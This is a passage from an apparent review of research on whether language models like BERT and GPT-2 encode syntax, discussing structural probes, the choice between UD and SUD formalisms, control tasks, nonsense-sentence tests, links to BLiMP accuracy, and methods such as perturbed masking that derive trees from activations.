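Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, made this comparison with ELMo and a multilingual BERT. They trained structural probes on UD treebanks in 13 languages and on the same treebanks converted to SUD. They also combined the distance and depth probes to produce directed trees. Their method allows links only from a shallower word to a deeper one, then selects the tree that gives every word one head and has the smallest total distance.

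On average, the trees agreed better with UD than with SUD. In BERT the advantage was 3 points of UAS at layer 7 and 4 points when the probe used a weighted average of all layers. The results varied widely by language. UD's advantage exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese, while in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the trees agreed better with SUD in many layers.

Kulmizev and colleagues checked whether SUD is simply harder to learn. They trained full parsers by fine-tuning BERT itself on the treebanks. The parsers reached an average UAS of 89.9 for UD and 89.6 for SUD, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they cut all the treebanks to the size of the smallest, the gap between the formalisms hardly changed.

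Tree height explains much of the preference. The height of a tree is the number of links from the root to the deepest word. In the running example it is two under UD and four under SUD. Across the 13 languages, the average is 4.20 under UD and 5.91 under SUD. UD's advantage in BERT and ELMo was larger in languages where height increased more from UD to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. The average for Japanese, which has many function words, rises from 4.40 to 8.18. The average for Korean barely changes, and Korean showed no clear preference.

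This could mean that the models represent shallow relations between content words more readily than long chains through function words. Or the probe might recover shallow trees better whatever the model represents. The parser result fits either explanation, because a full parser has much more freedom than a linear probe and also changes the model's activations. The experiment therefore confirms that the formalism affects the score, but it is only weak evidence that BERT's representations match UD better.

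The effect also appears with semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compared three formalisms that label these roles differently. In "Mary bought a book", Mary is "Arg0" in PropBank, an "Agent" in VerbNet and a "Buyer" in FrameNet. The study used English and German text annotated in all three formalisms, so that differences in subject matter or style could not affect the comparison. Its probe learned a weight for each layer of multilingual BERT, and these weights show which layers the probe relied on to predict a role.

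"A Matter of Framing: The Impact of Linguistic Formalism on Probing Results" found that the choice of formalism changed the results in linguistically meaningful ways, and that the method could even detect differences between the English and German versions of one formalism. A claim such as "BERT encodes semantic roles in its middle layers" is therefore incomplete without the name of the formalism. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the formalism from the difficulty of the classification task, because the English data had 5 role labels for PropBank, 23 for VerbNet and 189 for FrameNet.

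### One dependency tree, two generative analyses

Conclusion 2 concerns high scores. A model could agree closely with UD because UD captures part of a richer structure. Kennedy tested this with sentences that have the same dependency tree but different generative analyses, such as:

- They seemed to annoy him.
- They wanted to annoy him.

In the generative analysis of the "seemed" sentence, "they" starts out as the subject of "annoy" and moves to the front, which linguists call raising. In the "wanted" sentence, "they" is the subject of "wanted" from the start, and a silent pronoun is the subject of "annoy", which linguists call control. Many generative linguists also assume that a control verb takes a larger clause than a raising verb, with an extra layer above "to". That layer increases the distance in the tree between words in the first part of the sentence and words in the second. In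 the dependency trees of both sentences, "they" is two links from "annoy" and three from both "to" and "him".

Kennedy generated 33,120 such sentences from six raising verbs and six control verbs, and measured distances in two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, using probes trained on dependency trees from the Penn Treebank. If the activations contained only the dependency tree, the distances should have been the same for both types of sentence.

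| Pair of words | Control ("wanted") | Raising ("seemed") |
|---|---|---|
| they–annoy | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they–to | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they–him | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy–him (comparison) | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The three distances that cross into the second clause were longer with control verbs, and the comparison pair, which lies entirely inside that clause, showed no difference. The result for "to" is the weakest. The extra layer is supposed to lie above "to", so the distance between "they" and "to" should be longer in every model, but individually, only RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5 showed a significant difference. Kennedy suspects that function words with little meaning encode structure differently.

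Meaning could also explain the result. "Wanted" describes its subject as someone who wants something, whereas "seemed" gives its subject no such role. Kennedy concedes that this may be the cause, but argues that linguists cannot fully separate syntax from semantics anyway. Still, a difference in meaning would be much weaker evidence for a larger clause. The experiment is stronger evidence that probes trained on dependency trees respond to something those trees leave out.

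Chen and Chin's sentences address part of this problem. In a control experiment, they kept the main verb fixed and varied only the type of clause after it, and the finite and infinitival clauses still differed in the same order in all 13 models. They also swapped the activations of main verbs that take different types of clause. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the distance from the question word to the embedded subject and the distance from that subject to its verb in opposite directions.

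Chen and Chin's explanation by phases requires an additional assumption. A phase boundary separates the embedded subject from its verb in both "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?", which should increase the distance between them. In the finite clause, the two words also share an additional phase, which should reduce it. The measured distance falls, so they must assume that the reduction is larger than the increase, but phase theory does not predict the size of either effect in a neural network. They acknowledge that linguists did not propose phases as claims about the representations in language models.

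### Replies to the critique

Every measurement starts from a hypothesis, and a reference tree is a precise one. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) argues that explaining language, in a brain or a model, requires using the concepts of linguistic theory or reinventing them. Methods that derive structure from activations also make assumptions, often that words are the right units and that the structure is a tree. These points are a good answer to the charge that annotated trees presuppose the result. The trees also don't guarantee a positive result, since a probe trained on UD can fail, and it does much worse on activations from untrained networks.

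The reply doesn't solve the problem with low scores, because rejecting one hypothesis leaves the untested ones open, and most studies test only one formalism. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) calls it self-serving and unscientific to judge language models by how well they fit a particular theory of language. He is criticizing those who demand conformity with generative grammar, but the same objection would apply to a study that treated a low UD score as evidence of missing syntax.

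Defenders can also point out that many formalisms convert into one another. Kulmizev and colleagues, for example, made their SUD treebanks by converting UD ones. If a program can turn one tree into the other, the two may be different notations for the same analysis, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are for temperature. This is largely true of UD and SUD, so the 60% in the running example overstates how much they disagree about the sentence.

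A program that converts trees from one formalism to another can use labels and parts of speech, and it can apply different rules to different sentences. A structural probe applies the same linear map to every sentence, so two formalisms can be convertible into each other and still give different probe scores. Conversion also works only if the source trees contain the necessary information. No program can recover the difference between raising and control from Kennedy's dependency trees alone, because the two constructions have identical trees. The program would also need a list of which verbs belong to each class.

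McCoy's argument concerns whether a language model could contain formal structure at all. Futrell and Mahowald's 2025 article *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* had called the models "a proof of concept for gradient, usage-based theories of language". McCoy replied that neural networks can also implement generative theories, and described a method for making them do so. Researchers use a theory to define a space of possible languages, then train a network on many languages sampled from that space. This training makes the network quick to learn new languages of the same kind, and McCoy describes it as giving the network a version of Universal Grammar, the innate endowment that generative linguists propose.

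In 2020, McCoy and colleagues used a generative theory of syllable structure to shape how a network learns. The network learned new syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000, and it generalised to words longer than any it had seen. It could also learn languages that the theory rules out, but only with far more data.

McCoy suggests one way to understand this, using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. The network follows a discrete theory at the computational level, which concerns what a system computes, but everything is a matter of degree at the algorithmic level, which concerns how the system computes it. If ordinary language models are similar, researchers who compare a discrete tree with activations are comparing descriptions at different levels, and they should expect an imperfect match even from a model that implements the theory.

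Futrell and Mahowald accept that models could implement generative theories, and say that finding this in ordinary models would be a striking victory for generative grammar. But they argue that the models' success by itself favours the usage-based side, because the models grew out of the study of word distributions and overcame what had seemed that approach's main limitation, the inability to build hierarchical structure. McCoy's experiments show that networks can acquire a formal bias when researchers train them for it, but they don't settle this point, because McCoy leaves open whether existing models have such a bias.

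Both sides agree that a network can contain hierarchical structure, so critics of annotated trees cannot argue that vectors are unable to encode a tree. Futrell and Mahowald raise the possibility that a grammar might correctly describe a model's use of language even if no activation encoded its trees, in which case neither a probe nor a derived tree would detect it. They compare linguistic structure to belief, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, and probably nothing in the brain consistently corresponds to a belief, yet beliefs help to predict what people do. If a grammar works the same way, a low probe score would not be evidence against it, and researchers would have to test it on the sentences that the model accepts and rejects, as generative linguists do with speakers.

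## What a high probe score does and does not show

Suppose everyone accepted the UD tree for "She has slept in the garden", and a probe recovered all five of its links from a model's activations. This would directly support only the claim that the tree is decodable, meaning that a program can be trained to compute it from the activations. We would need more evidence to show that the model represents the tree or uses it. The model represents the tree if the activations record the grammatical links themselves, and not merely facts that tend to accompany them, such as that people sleep and gardens don't. It uses the tree if its predictions depend on those links.

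Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, reviewed research on syntax in language models and found contradictory results about whether the models contain it. They trace much of the conflict to researchers leaving unclear which aspect of syntax they are studying and what question they are asking about it. One of their concerns about probing is that a property can be decoded from a model even if the model never uses it.

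### How much of the score comes from the probe

A flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned from the treebank. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose the real task is to label words with their parts of speech. A probe could succeed by memorising that "walk" is a verb (an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025), without using anything the model encodes about the sentence. In the control task, the researcher gives every word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, so "garden" might always be an adverb and "slept" always a determiner. Because the labels are random, grammatical knowledge can't help predict them, and the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity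 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On part-of-speech labelling, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. The networks were more accurate at predicting each word's head, a harder task. Redesigning the networks made them more selective with a relatively small loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to constrain them, often didn't make them more selective. These results favour simple probes, such as the structural probe, which is a single matrix.

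Researchers still recommend control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that the random labels make the task unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in a control task, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels.

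Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although another test there had indicated the opposite. The study therefore questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels. To look up a word's random label, a probe must identify the word, and the activations supply that information. Selectivity is thus useful evidence against memorisation, but it doesn't show whether a probe found grammar or something that correlates with it.

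The way researchers train a probe also affects the score, even if they keep its size the same. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a parser that learns the same kind of matrix. The structural probe tries to match the tree distance between every pair of words. The parser's loss concerns only whole trees:

```
loss = total length of the reference tree's links
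       − total length of the minimum spanning tree's links
```

With the invented distances from the earlier example, the lengths of the five UD links total 1.2 + 0.8 + 1.6 + 1.1 + 0.7 = 5.4. The spanning tree, which contains slept–in instead of slept–garden, totals 5.1, so the parser's loss is 0.3. Training can reduce this loss to zero by making slept–garden shorter than slept–in. The error of 0.4 for She–garden adds to the structural probe's loss but not to the parser's.

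Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained a structural probe and a parser on the final layer of multilingual BERT, using Universal Dependencies treebanks in nine languages. The parser had the higher undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English. But the structural probe's predicted distances correlated better with tree distances in all nine. When the researchers built trees from each model's predictions and measured distances within those trees, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006.

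Each method thus did best on the measure closest to its training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because researchers understand it better, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should justify it. The 11.1-point difference is twice the 5.5 points between ELMo and the best layer of BERT-large in Hewitt and Manning's results. This makes a single UUAS score a poor estimate of how much syntax a model contains, though it doesn't invalidate comparisons between models made with the same probe.

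One reviewer objected that because the parser's training builds in the tree, the parser could no longer show whether trees had arisen in the model on their own. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into distances. The reply seems right, and it applies to any probe trained on a treebank.

### Grammar or word meaning

Even a probe that memorises nothing might rely on word meaning. Linguists have long separated grammar from meaning with sentences such as Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, used this idea to test probes, with sentences named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", which is full of invented words.

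In one study, researchers replaced words in the test sentences of an English UD treebank with invented, English-looking words such as "provicated". Each replacement kept the original word's detailed part of speech, including features such as tense and number, so the reference tree stayed the same. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions. If the probes relied on grammar alone, the scores should have been equal.

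With a probe trained like the parser above, the UUAS of the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than word vectors with no information about the surrounding sentence. The models did less well against the baselines with the structural probe. Its baseline ignored the words and predicted the links most frequent in training sentences of the same length. On the invented words, BERT's lead in correlation over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

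Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that these probes partly rely on meaning, so nobody should cite the probes' scores as evidence about syntax. The weakness may lie in the probes rather than the models, so they don't conclude that the models lack syntax. Testing this would require training probes on invented words as well, and they didn't have enough of these words. Presumably, most of the invented words also never appeared in the models' training data, so some of the drop in scores may be due to unfamiliar input rather than missing meaning.

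The nonsense treebanks of Arps and colleagues avoid this problem by using real words. A word can replace another only if it occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. So a verb with a subject and an object is replaced by another verb that can take both. The table shows the share of words for which DepProbe found the right head in a masked model (multilingual BERT) and a left-to-right model (mGPT).

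| Language | BERT, ordinary text (%) | Drop on nonsense (points) | mGPT, ordinary text (%) | Drop on nonsense (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

The drops are much smaller than in the Jabberwocky test, although the numbers are hard to compare because the probes, models and measures differ. This may be partly because a real verb still carries information about which dependents it usually takes, while an invented one carries very little. Probe scores were worse when Arps and colleagues ignored the relations and chose replacements only by part of speech and language-specific rules. The probes may therefore rely on the grammatical patterns individual words usually appear in, as well as on sentence structure.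 Many linguists would count those patterns as grammar, so relying on them is less of a problem than relying on meaning.

Models trained on scrambled text pose a more serious problem for claims about representation. Kulmizev and Nivre report that Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words, and a dependency probe could still decode trees from them with considerable accuracy. To some extent, the probe even worked on a model trained on randomly drawn words. That model had no chance to learn English word order, on which English grammar depends heavily. Kulmizev and Nivre caution that languages also mark structure in other ways, so shuffling doesn't remove all evidence of syntax. Still, decoding a tree well doesn't establish that the model learned the grammar that produced it.

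### Whether models use what probes find

If probe scores measured the grammatical knowledge that models use, models with higher scores should make fewer grammatical errors. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters, including 21 left-to-right models. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 English test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

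Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each model: the structural probe, a variant of it, and a probe that predicts each word's head. They selected the best layer using Penn Treebank text and applied the probes to the grammatical BLiMP sentences. They then fitted a line to test whether a model's probe score predicted its BLiMP accuracy. For the structural probe, 10 more points of UUAS were associated with only 1.3 more points of BLiMP accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant. The structural probe's score accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models. The score of the probe that predicts heads had no predictive value.

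The results for separate grammatical phenomena were hardly better. Probe scores were significantly related to accuracy only for agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in "girls" and "themselves", and only with two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this was a coincidence. They also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words are in an older word-vector model, which has no access to sentence structure. The control probe's scores significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, such as "broke" rather than "broken". One isolated correlation is therefore weak evidence that syntactic representations explain the result.

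A UUAS covers the whole sentence, but most BLiMP pairs depend on a single relation, so the researchers also examined four difficult test sets link by link. For subject-verb agreement, for example, they checked whether the probe found the link between subject and verb. On three of the four sets, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases for most models, about as often as two unrelated series of coin tosses would match. Whole-sentence scores tracked the models' success little better. Only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the sentences they judged correctly.

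This is strong evidence against using a probe score to estimate how well a model handles grammar, but much weaker evidence that models don't use the trees. The 32 models differ in many ways, including vocabulary and training data, and these differences could determine their BLiMP scores even if every model used its trees. The probes can find only structure that a linear map can extract, and their reference trees came from an automatic parser, which makes errors. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, remarking that they had found no correlation whose cause they could investigate. But an intervention would still be informative, because a model could depend on an internal tree even if probe scores failed to predict accuracy across models.

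Another way to study whether a model uses syntax is to teach it more syntax and see whether it performs better. Kulmizev and Nivre discuss experiments in which Glavaš and Vulić trained BERT and RoBERTa as parsers before training them on tasks such as paraphrase detection. The models became nearly state-of-the-art parsers, but their performance on the other tasks barely improved. The models may already have learned the syntax they needed, or the tasks may not have required it. Kulmizev and Nivre argue that to conclude syntax was unnecessary, researchers would have to show that a model had learned it, that what it learned affected its behaviour on the task, and that performance still didn't improve.

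Interventions test most directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, because they change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Tucker and colleagues (2021), cited by Agarwal and colleagues, edited information that a probe had identified and changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways, though the effects were not consistent across models or probes. Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024), whose work Graichen and colleagues describe, found a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. When they pushed its activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted number of the verb flipped. This is good evidence that the model uses information about number, but it could do so without building a complete dependency tree.

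Most studies do not include such a test. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 85% of 147 studies that used probes reported recovering syntactic information, but only 19% of the studies reviewed used interventions. The 85% figure is based on researchers' own conclusions, and Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results. It also weights studies with weak and strong baselines equally.

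In the review, the models' median accuracy on BLiMP was above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. Success in probing studies showed no comparable differences between phenomena. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further support for the view that successful probing does not reliably measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them.

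### What decodability is still evidence for

Defenders of probing can accept most of this and still argue that the scores show something about what training produces. When Arps and colleagues trained the same probe on versions of BERT with random weights, or on word vectors that contained no context, it did far worse. The smallest gap, on nonsense text, was 15.9 points on a score that requires both the right head and the right relation. Since the probe and its training data were the same, the treebank alone can't explain the difference. Something in the trained model's activations makes the trees easier to recover. Graichen and colleagues also conclude, even allowing for publication bias, that transformers encode a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge.

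This reply is sound as far as decoding goes. Kulmizev and Nivre separate the questions of whether a model does learn, can learn and needs to learn some aspect of syntax. One correctly interpreted positive result shows that a model can learn something, but even many failures don't prove that it can't. Probing results with good baselines can therefore answer a sceptic who says that predicting words could never produce information about sentence structure. They can't show that the model needs this information, and the experiments with scrambled text leave some doubt about how much of it is grammar.

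A high average can also hide failure on rare constructions. Kulmizev and Nivre point to older research on parsers that had respectable overall scores but close to zero accuracy on some constructions with long-distance links. Such links are rare in ordinary text, so they barely affect an average. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that undirected, unlabelled trees are a much reduced version of syntax. By the formula they cite, a six-word sentence has 1,296 possible trees of this kind, but about 470 billion if each link also has a direction and one of 36 labels. A probe that has learned which shapes are common therefore has a much easier task when researchers score only undirected links.

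If linguists agreed on a single tree for every sentence, probe scores would no longer depend on the choice between formalisms such as UD and SUD, but all the problems in this section would remain. The 11.1-point gap between the parser and the structural probe arose with the same reference trees, as did the drops on invented words and the weak relationship between probe scores and BLiMP. A low score would still be ambiguous, because a model could organise sentences differently from people. Even trees extracted without training a probe could reflect word meaning, and the model might not use them.

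## Building trees from a model's own activations

A structural probe learns from a treebank which parts of an activation to use. Other methods compute a tree from the model's activations or attention patterns without fitting a probe to annotated trees. Perturbed masking measures how much each word affects the model's activation for every other word. Distance-based methods compare the activations or attention patterns of neighbouring words. Tree projections compare a phrase's activations in context with those the model computes without access to the rest of the sentence.

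Most of the experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used BERT, GPT-2 and other models of that generation, or small transformers trained for a single task, so they are poor evidence about what current systems encode. However, any newer method has to make the same procedural choices, and these affect the results a good deal.

### Perturbed masking

Perturbed masking, the method of Wu and colleagues, relies on BERT's training in predicting hidden words. To find out how much "garden" matters to "the", a researcher hides "the" and records the vector that BERT computes at the blank in "She has slept in ___ garden". The researcher then hides "garden" as well and records the vector at the same position in "She has slept in ___ ___". The only difference between the two inputs is "garden", so any difference between the two vectors is due to that word. In symbols, the impact of word j on word i is

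```
f(i, j) = d( H(x \ {i})_i ,  H(x \ {i, j})_i )
```

Here x \ {i} is the sentence with word i hidden, H(…)_i is the vector at position i, and d is a measure of distance. For d, Wu and colleagues tried the Euclidean distance between the vectors and the difference in the probability BERT gives word i. If BERT splits a word into several tokens, they hide all its tokens together.

Repeating this for every pair of words fills a table called the impact matrix. A six-word sentence has 30 ordered pairs, and 21 masked versions of the sentence are enough to measure them all: six with one word hidden and 15 with two. The matrix need not be symmetric, because "garden" may affect "the" more than "the" affects "garden". To keep the example simple, suppose the impacts between the words of "slept in the garden" are the same in both directions, with these invented values:

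| | in | the | garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **slept** | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **in** | | 2 | 6 |
| **the** | | | 7 |

A decoder is a program that turns the matrix into a tree by choosing the set of links with the largest total impact. Taking the strongest pairs first gives the–garden (7), in–garden (6) and slept–in (5), which connect all four words and add up to 18. All three links are in the SUD tree, but only two are in the UD tree, which has slept–garden instead of slept–in. The same output therefore has a UUAS of 100% under SUD and 67% under UD.

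The decision was also close, since the links of the UD tree add up to 17. If the impact between "slept" and "garden" had been 5.5 instead of 4, the decoder would have returned the UD tree. The finished tree doesn't show how narrow the margin was.

Real impacts differ by direction, so Wu and colleagues used two standard algorithms for directed trees. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm considers every tree in which each word except the root has one head, and Eisner's algorithm also excludes trees with crossing links. The impact matrix doesn't identify the root, so they took it from the annotated tree, both for their method and for the baselines. They acknowledge that this may raise the scores slightly. They tested on 7,422 short sentences from the Penn Treebank, converted to UD, and 1,000 English sentences from PUD, a UD treebank.

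| Trees | Short Penn Treebank sentences, UAS (%) | PUD, UAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Euclidean distance, no crossing links | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| BERT, probabilities, no crossing links | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| BERT, Euclidean distance, crossing links allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Each word depends on the next | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Each word depends on the previous | 20.6 | 10.7 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

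The procedure gives far worse trees when BERT has random weights, so BERT's training on text matters. On PUD, the best of the three versions beats the next-word rule by 6.7 points, but the other two score below it. Whether BERT beats that rule on PUD therefore depends on the choice of distance and on whether crossing links are banned, and neither is part of BERT. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the dependencies BERT has learned are simple and local.

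BERT's lead over the next-word rule on PUD grows if the score ignores the direction of links, with BERT's trees recovering 52.1% of the links and the rule 39.9%. Wu and colleagues also report neutral edge direction, which also accepts a link to the head of a word's head. On this measure BERT's trees score 69.6% and the rule 41.2%. Some of the errors in the table are therefore disagreements about conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method makes "on" the head of "Sunday", as SUD does, while UD does the opposite. Wu and colleagues take such cases as proof that BERT "has learned its own syntax", but later researchers have disputed this conclusion.

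One word may also help BERT predict another because the two often occur together or belong to the same topic. The impact matrix doesn't separate these influences from grammatical ones.

### Phrases from the impact matrix

The impact matrix can also yield a constituency tree. The decoder cuts the sentence where words on the same side have large impacts on each other and words on opposite sides have small ones, then cuts each piece in the same way. In "slept in the garden", the average impact across the cut is 3.33 if the cut comes after "slept", 3.25 after "in" and 5.67 after "the". The decoder cuts after "in", where this average is lowest and the resulting pieces, "slept in" and "the garden", have high internal averages of 5 and 7. This gives the tree [[slept in] [the garden]].

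But the dependency tree from the same matrix links "garden" to "in" and "the" to "garden", which makes "in the garden" a phrase if "slept" is the root. The two decoders' trees then differ on whether "in the garden" is a phrase, though both come from the same six numbers.

Wu and colleagues' constituency decoder also favours right-branching trees. After each cut, it separates the first word on the right-hand side from everything that follows. They included this rule because earlier systems had a similar bias, so a comparison without the rule would have been unfair.

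With the rule, BERT's trees have an F1 of 58.0% on the short sentences, against 56.7% for the right-branching baseline. On the standard Penn Treebank test set, the figures are 42.1% and 39.8%. Removing the rule costs 0.9 points there, which leaves a lead of 1.4 points. The averages hide larger differences between types of phrase:

| Phrases found in the test set (%) | BERT's trees | Right-branching baseline |
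|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| Prepositional phrases | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| Verb phrases | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| Subordinate clauses | 51.9 | 68.8 |

BERT's trees score little better overall than a baseline that always branches right, but they contain information about English that the baseline lacks. They do worse than the baseline on verb phrases and clauses. These often run to the end of an English sentence, so the baseline finds many of them without using any information about the words.

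Wu and colleagues also hid whole segments of scientific abstracts to find out how the segments depend on one another. About 34% of the resulting links were correct, compared with 41.5% for a rule that attaches each segment to the one before it.

Reviewers called these scores underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied that the method was never guaranteed to match human annotation, since it doesn't learn from any. They describe the scores as a lower bound on how well one can parse with BERT without supervision, which is reasonable because a better procedure could extract more from the same model. They also call the extracted structure the "natural" syntax inherent in BERT, which is harder to defend because the structure depends so much on the decoder and the distance.

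They also argued that the trees were useful, based on tests with a program that classifies opinions in reviews. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the program uses distances in the tree to connect "great" with "salads". On restaurant reviews, its accuracy was 81.2% with BERT's trees, 81.0% with trees from a standard parser and 80.8% with chains of neighbouring words. On laptop reviews, the corresponding figures were 76.0%, 76.1% and 74.4%.

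Dai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Does syntax matter?*, repeated the test with three such programs. Trees from BERT and RoBERTa usually did worse than the parser's trees and only slightly better than chains. They often resembled chains, with about 70% of their links joining neighbouring words, compared with about 50% in the parser's trees. Dai and colleagues suggest that training on hidden words makes a model rely on neighbours. However, they didn't test quite the same trees as Wu and colleagues, because they allowed crossing links and used layer 11, where trees had given the best results on the opinion task.

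### Distances between neighbouring words

A simpler way to find phrases is to compare only neighbouring words. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, noticed that an attention head often gave similar lists of weights to words in the same phrase, such as "the price of plastics". If two neighbours have very different lists, a phrase boundary may lie between them.

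The method computes a distance for each gap between neighbouring words and splits the sentence at the largest one. It then splits each part at its own largest distance, until only single words remain. Suppose the distances for the running example are

```
She  0.5  has  0.2  slept  0.6  in  0.3  the  0.1  garden
```

The largest distance separates "She has slept" from "in the garden". The next splits separate "She" from "has slept" and "in" from "the garden", which gives

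 [in [the garden]]]

Three of its five phrases are in the reference tree: the whole sentence, "in the garden" and "the garden". The F1 is 60%.

The right-branching baseline is a special case of this procedure. If the distances fall from left to right, as in 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, each split removes one word from the left, which gives [She [has [slept [in [the garden]]]]]. This is the reference tree, so the baseline scores 100% on this sentence.

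Kim and colleagues also tried pushing their trees in this direction. They added an amount to each distance that is largest at the first gap and falls evenly to zero at the last:

```
new d_i = d_i + λ × (average distance) × (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))
```

Here i is the gap's position, m is the total number of gaps, and λ sets the strength of the preference. With λ = 1.5, the value they used, the distances above become 1.01, 0.58, 0.86, 0.43 and 0.10. The first split separates "She" from the rest, and the tree becomes [She [[has slept] [in [the garden]]]]. F1 rises to 80% with no change to the model.

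The table shows F1 on the Penn Treebank test set for the eight models they studied.

| Model | No added preference (%) | With right-branching preference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 | 42.3 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 | 46.7 |

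The right-branching baseline, which ignores the words, scores 39.4%. Without the added preference, only XLNet-base beats it, by 0.7 points. XLNet-base with random weights scores about 20%, only slightly above random trees, so training on text accounts for about half of XLNet-base's score.

With the added preference, all eight models beat the baseline. Kim and colleagues based the preference on English and note that other languages would need different ones. Still, for XLNet-base, the combination scores well above either part alone, so the model must contribute something the baseline lacks. Models designed to induce trees scored between 47.3% and 55.2% in the same comparison.

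The models again help mostly with smaller phrases. Without the added preference, XLNet-base's trees contain 56% of the noun phrases and 68% of the adverb phrases, compared with 24% and 38% for the baseline. But they contain only 26% of the verb phrases, compared with 71% for the baseline. Perturbed masking showed a similar pattern using quite different measurements, so the pattern is less likely to be an artifact of either procedure.

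Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on sentences from MNLI, a dataset for testing inference, using an automatic parser's trees as the reference. These sentences are shorter, and the right-branching baseline rose to 51.9%. No model beat this baseline without the added preference, which raised the best score to 54.9%.

None of this required training, but it did require annotated trees. Kim and colleagues could use any of three distances for activations, taken from any layer, or either of two for attention patterns, taken from any attention head or the average of a layer's heads. They tried all 348 combinations for each of the smaller models and 888 for each of the larger ones, and chose the one that agreed best with a separate set of annotated sentences. This is much less fitting than training a structural probe, which learns tens of thousands of values, but the treebank still influenced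 the results. In seven of the eight models, the best combination without the added preference used attention patterns, so these trees mostly don't come from activations in the strict sense.

Kim and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the treebank to calculate the distances. With activations from XLNet-base, it reached 65.1%, so the activations contain far more information about phrases than simple distances reveal. With an untrained, randomly initialized XLNet-base, it reached 41.2%, which is still higher than any of the eight trained models scored with simple distances and no added preference. The probe itself therefore contributed to the score, which derived trees are supposed to avoid.

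An attention head also gives only a partial view of a model. Millière describes studies in which single heads quite accurately followed particular relations, such as that between a verb and its object. But Htut and colleagues (2019), whom Wu and colleagues cite, found no head that could parse whole sentences.

### Tree projections

The methods above return a tree even if the model's computation isn't tree-like. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how tree-like a transformer's computation is.

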